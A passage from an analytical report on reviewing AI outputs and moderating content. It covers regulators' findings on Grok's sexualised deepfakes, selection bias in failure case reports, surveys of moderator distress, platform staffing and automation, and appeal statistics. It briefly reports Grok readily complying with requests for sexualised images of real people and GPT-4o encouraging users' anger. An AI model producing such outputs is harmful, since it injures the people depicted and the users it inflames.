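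The restrictions also had gaps. X announced in January that it would block pictures of real people in revealing clothing in places where such pictures were illegal, but Siddiqui and colleagues report that US users could still make them in the Grok app afterwards. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on the platform.

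X was also slow to remove existing pictures. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Many of the pictures X removed had probably already reached most of their audience.

By 6 March, X Corp. had removed 126 posts with child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images in response to reports from users in Canada. That figure excludes any posts the company found in its own searches, but it is far below the estimates of what Grok produced. xAI told the commissioner that it had no reliable way to count such images on the separate app, so it could not show whether its fixes there had worked.

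### What regulators have decided

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, concluded in June 2026 that both companies had broken the country's privacy law. X Corp. had said the episode showed that its incident response was effective, but Dufresne disagreed because the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce their main technical restrictions. His office also found that strong safeguards before launch could likely have prevented the harmful pictures while still letting people edit images. The office did not measure this effect, but its judgement is plausible given the evidence that Grok readily obeyed requests for such pictures.

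Dufresne recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could prove that their safeguards worked. They refused, and Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* quotes Dufresne as saying "I can't force them to do it." The companies did agree to a yearly outside audit with statistics on how well the safeguards work. If published, these statistics could provide the measure of success that has been missing so far.

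Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January and has not reached a conclusion. In October, it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission is also still investigating. X must report every year on the serious risks its service creates, but none of its three reports so far mentions Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One report rates the spread of child abuse material on X as a low risk. An EU ban on AI tools for making fake nudes took effect at the start of December 2026, but Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce its existing ones.

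### Why failures are a biased sample

In four of the five cases, people had done some kind of checking before release. The same pattern would appear even if review worked well, so it doesn't show that review is nearly useless. Suppose companies plan to launch 100 products with serious faults, and people review 90 of them. If reviewers stop 80% of those, they prevent 72 harmful launches. The other 18 reviewed products still cause harm, as do the 10 unreviewed ones, so almost two-thirds of the public failures would have passed a review.

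Those 72 would rarely make the news. A company that finds a dangerous fault in testing usually fixes it quietly. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra became public largely because OpenAI had already planned its launch. Nobody can calculate how well companies' reviews work without knowing how many faults they catch as well as how many they miss.

Some failures are also much easier to discover than others. Outsiders could count Grok's pictures because @Grok posted them in public. They could not read the private conversations in which GPT-4o encouraged people's anger, so there is much less evidence of harm from GPT-4o, whether or not it did less harm. The Post's test results became known because somebody leaked them. A bad chatbot from a small company, with few users and no leaks, may never appear in a case report.

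The people involved also have reasons to slant their accounts. Former employees may remember their warnings as clearer than they were, and companies prefer to blame hostile users or an unforeseeable fault. OpenAI admitted a mistake, but outsiders still have only its account of what the testers reported.

Companies could collect better evidence by recording every objection that reviewers raise before a launch, what managers did about it, and whether the predicted problem appeared in use. Across 50 launches, such a log would show how often the reviewers' objections proved right and how often serious faults appeared that nobody had mentioned. It would also include the launches that went well, which case reports almost always leave out.

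## Surveys and staffing records: what review costs

An organisation that wants to avoid launches like these can hire more reviewers, but review also causes some harm. Reviewers may spend hours a day looking at abuse, and they also block harmless outputs. Surveys of content moderators measure the harm to staff. Platforms' reports under the Digital Services Act show how many people do this work and how often users win their appeals.

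### Distress among content moderators

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material, such as terrorism and child abuse. On standard questionnaires, 48.5% of the moderators scored above the cut-off for probable depression and 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Among the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma, the PTSD figure was 47.8%.

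This survey had no comparison group, so the researchers also assessed 19 moderators in the Seattle area and 26 people there who did technical support or labelled harmless data.

| Measure | Moderators (19) | Comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by clinical interview | 1 person | Nobody |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42.1% | 30.8% |
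| Current mood disorder, by clinical interview | 3 people | Nobody |
| Past major depression, by clinical interview | 11 people | 7 people |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 10.5% | 38.5% |

Five of the moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but interviewers diagnosed it in only one, so the questionnaire figures for the larger sample are probably too high as well. The groups' questionnaire results for PTSD and depression did not differ significantly. Gauthier and colleagues calculate that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but that figure is based on three people.

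Interviewers also rated the moderators' trauma symptoms as much more severe than the comparison group's, but they rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. Repeated exposure at work counts as one, so all 19 moderators qualified, while only one person in the comparison group did. Nearly everyone in that group therefore seems to have scored zero automatically.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports a survey answered by 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. About 24% of respondents had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between distress and daily hours of exposure, perhaps because few of their participants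 spent more than about four hours a day on such content.

Half of the 89 people in Spence and DeMarco's survey who had moved from customer support to moderation said their wellbeing had improved. The surveys leave out people who had already quit, who may have been the most distressed. They show that a large minority of moderators are struggling, but they can't show how much of this the work causes.

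### People who label and test for AI developers

Developers need people to label harmful text so that software can learn to recognise it. In 2023, Time magazine interviewed four workers in Kenya who had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI through Sama, an outsourcing company. All four said the work had scarred them mentally. Four interviews are too few to show how common such harm is, and there seems to be no survey of these labellers comparable to those of moderators. Gauthier and colleagues studied data labellers, but included only those who did not expect to see distressing content.

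Red-teamers may face a similar risk, since they deliberately provoke harmful outputs. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper on their mental health, draws on research about moderators. It describes contract workers who lacked adequate health insurance, and moderators who avoided counselling because they feared traumatising the counsellor.

### Which protections work

Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure but did not test any. A proper test would randomly assign moderators to different limits and follow them for months.

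*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which blurring and image filters reduced moderators' negative feelings without making them less efficient. But blurring can't help someone who has to read a violent text, and a reviewer may need to remove the blur to judge a difficult picture. In another study, moderators saw cute or awe-inspiring images during breaks, and the experienced ones reported more stress.

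The evidence on counselling is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but not significantly less distress. This comparison could underestimate the benefit if moderators in the worst condition were the most likely to seek help. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed.

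Savio and colleagues, who work for the outsourcing company TaskUs, studied its resilience training among 311 of its moderators. Secondary trauma did not rise significantly in the first 16 months of employment, while burnout rose slightly. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, and only 131 people answered the last survey. Some of the others may have left because the work upset them.

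### Does approval before release spare staff?

Approving outputs before release can reduce later complaints, but staff have to review far more material than if they only checked reports, as the example of a million AI pictures showed. Reported material is also more likely to be harmful. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists about 654,000 user notices of allegedly illegal content in the EU in six months, and staff acted on 19% of them.

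Facebook group leaders also spent a larger share of their time on moderation after they turned on post approvals, even though members reported far fewer posts.

Approval also exposes staff to harmful pictures that nobody would have reported, and to some that nobody else would have seen. Reviewers in the example see all 1,000 harmful pictures, compared with 800 if they wait for reports. This may still be worthwhile for published outputs, since 1,000 viewings by staff prevent 60,000 by the public.

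Review before release looks much worse for private replies. If 1,000 harmful replies would each reach one user, reviewers who catch 60% of them spare 600 users but read all 1,000 themselves. Review could still be worthwhile if the user is a child, or a patient about to act on bad advice. The kind of harm also matters, because a wrong drug dose can injure a patient but is unlikely to traumatise the reviewer who reads it.

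### How many people do the work

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first EU reports required to follow a common format. The table combines moderator numbers with the paper's counts of actions that platforms took on their own initiative in the second half of 2025. The Meta and TikTok staffing figures come from Social Media Today.

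| Platform | Actions | EU moderators | Actions per moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 228 million | About 7,700 | About 30,000 |
| TikTok | 259 million | 3,674 | About 70,000 |
| YouTube, including adverts | 78 million | 6,024 | About 13,000 |

These ratios mostly reflect how much each platform automates, so they don't show that TikTok's moderators work five times as hard as YouTube's. The counts are also unreliable. TikTok reported 259 million actions here but only 169 million in the EU's database of individual decisions, although the two figures should match.

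In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. Its 3,738 moderators handled the other 6 million or so, roughly 13 each per working day. Moderators at large platforms may handle 600 or more cases a day, so removal counts probably leave out most of what they review.

Language coverage is patchy. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reports that TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish in 2024. The company had cut its English, French and German teams while adding moderators without a specific language. YouTube does not assign its 6,024 moderators to languages, and Trujillo and colleagues found no explanation of what these moderators do. Moderators who don't assess language can still recognise a violent video but may miss a threat in Maltese.

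### Sending only uncertain items to people

Most platforms let software handle the clear cases and send some of the rest to human reviewers. On Facebook, software chooses items for human review based on how severe they are, how quickly they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Meta's figures for the EU in the first half of 2025 show which removals involved people.

| Type of violation | Posts removed | Removed automatically |
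|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 378,000 | 77% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% |
| All types | 23.8 million | 81% |

Software removes most of the spam, so human reviewers handle a larger share of threats and insults. Bullying and violence made up about 9% of all removals but 40% of those that were not automatic.

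The million-picture example shows how this affects costs. Meta reports that Facebook's software catches 52% of violations and that 96% of what it flags is a real violation. Suppose a filter this good blocks 520 of the 1,000 harmful pictures. It sends human reviewers the 20,000 pictures it classifies with the least confidence, including 380 of the other 480 harmful ones, and publishes the rest.

| | People approve everything | Software sorts first |
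|---|---|---|
| Hours of review | 2,800 | 56 |
| Harmful pictures stopped | 600 | 748 |
| Harmless pictures blocked | 19,980 | About 410 |
| Harmful pictures that staff see | 1,000 | 380 |
| Harmful pictures per hour of review | 0.4 | 7 |

Sorting cuts the work by 98% and the staff's total exposure to harmful material by 62%, but reviewers see about 19 times as much of it per hour. One person doing all the work would see 380 harmful pictures in a week and a half. If seven people did one day each, they would see about 54 each. Spence and DeMarco's results give some reason to split the work this way, since moderators exposed weekly or monthly were less distressed than those exposed daily.

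The benefit depends on how well the software measures its own uncertainty. If only half of the remaining 480 harmful pictures reached reviewers, the total stopped would drop to 664. Reviewers may also catch fewer than 60% of the harmful pictures they see, because the software has already handled the easy cases. Even so, a similar arrangement produced the best results in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

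### Replacing reviewers at Meta and TikTok

Both companies are now automating much more of the work. TikTok's EU moderation staff fell by 41% between its October 2024 report and the first half of 2026. In August 2025 the company announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported further cuts in Asia and Europe, and *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported cuts affecting moderators in the United States.

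Software did not take over all of these jobs. Israel (2026) reported in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that the two companies were moving part of the work in Ireland and Spain to other locations.

AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reports that Meta wants AI to handle more than 90% of the review workload for certain content formats by the end of the year, so Hutchinson's headline overstates the plan. Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to 5,900 within months.

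The evidence on whether moderation got worse is limited. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage in which employees told the Guardian that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. They also said that the AI often removed harmless posts and handled nuance poorly, especially outside English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, but it does not seem to have published how it ran those tests.

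User reports are also inconclusive. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, reports of child sexual exploitation rose by about 22% on Instagram and fell by about 17% on Facebook. The two platforms share moderators, so staff cuts alone can't easily explain the difference. Instagram was also gaining users.

The best measure would be prevalence, the share of views that go to harmful content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows that it was mostly steady in late 2025, before the largest cuts. But Meta plans to use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports. If the reported figure then changes, outsiders won't know whether prevalence changed or only the way Meta measures it.

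### Wrong removals and appeals

Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in a quarter. For 200 billion items, that limit would be 200 million wrong removals. The share of removals that were wrong would be more informative. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct, according to Social Media Today. Software made about 105 million removals in that time, so about 2.5 million would have been mistakes.

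The figure is much higher for appealed decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. Independent settlement bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025.

These figures can all be true together, because people mostly appeal when they think they are right. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 24 of them wrongly. If users appeal 20 of the wrong removals and 47 of the correct ones, the platform should reverse 30% of the appeals, even though only 2.4% of its removals were wrong. The reversal rate also leaves out everyone who gave up without appealing.

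An organisation that reviews AI outputs before release can't rely on complaints to find the ones it held by mistake, because there is no human author to appeal and the people who might have benefited don't know the outputs existed. It would have to give a random sample of held outputs to a second reviewer, which adds to the staff's workload and their exposure to harmful material.
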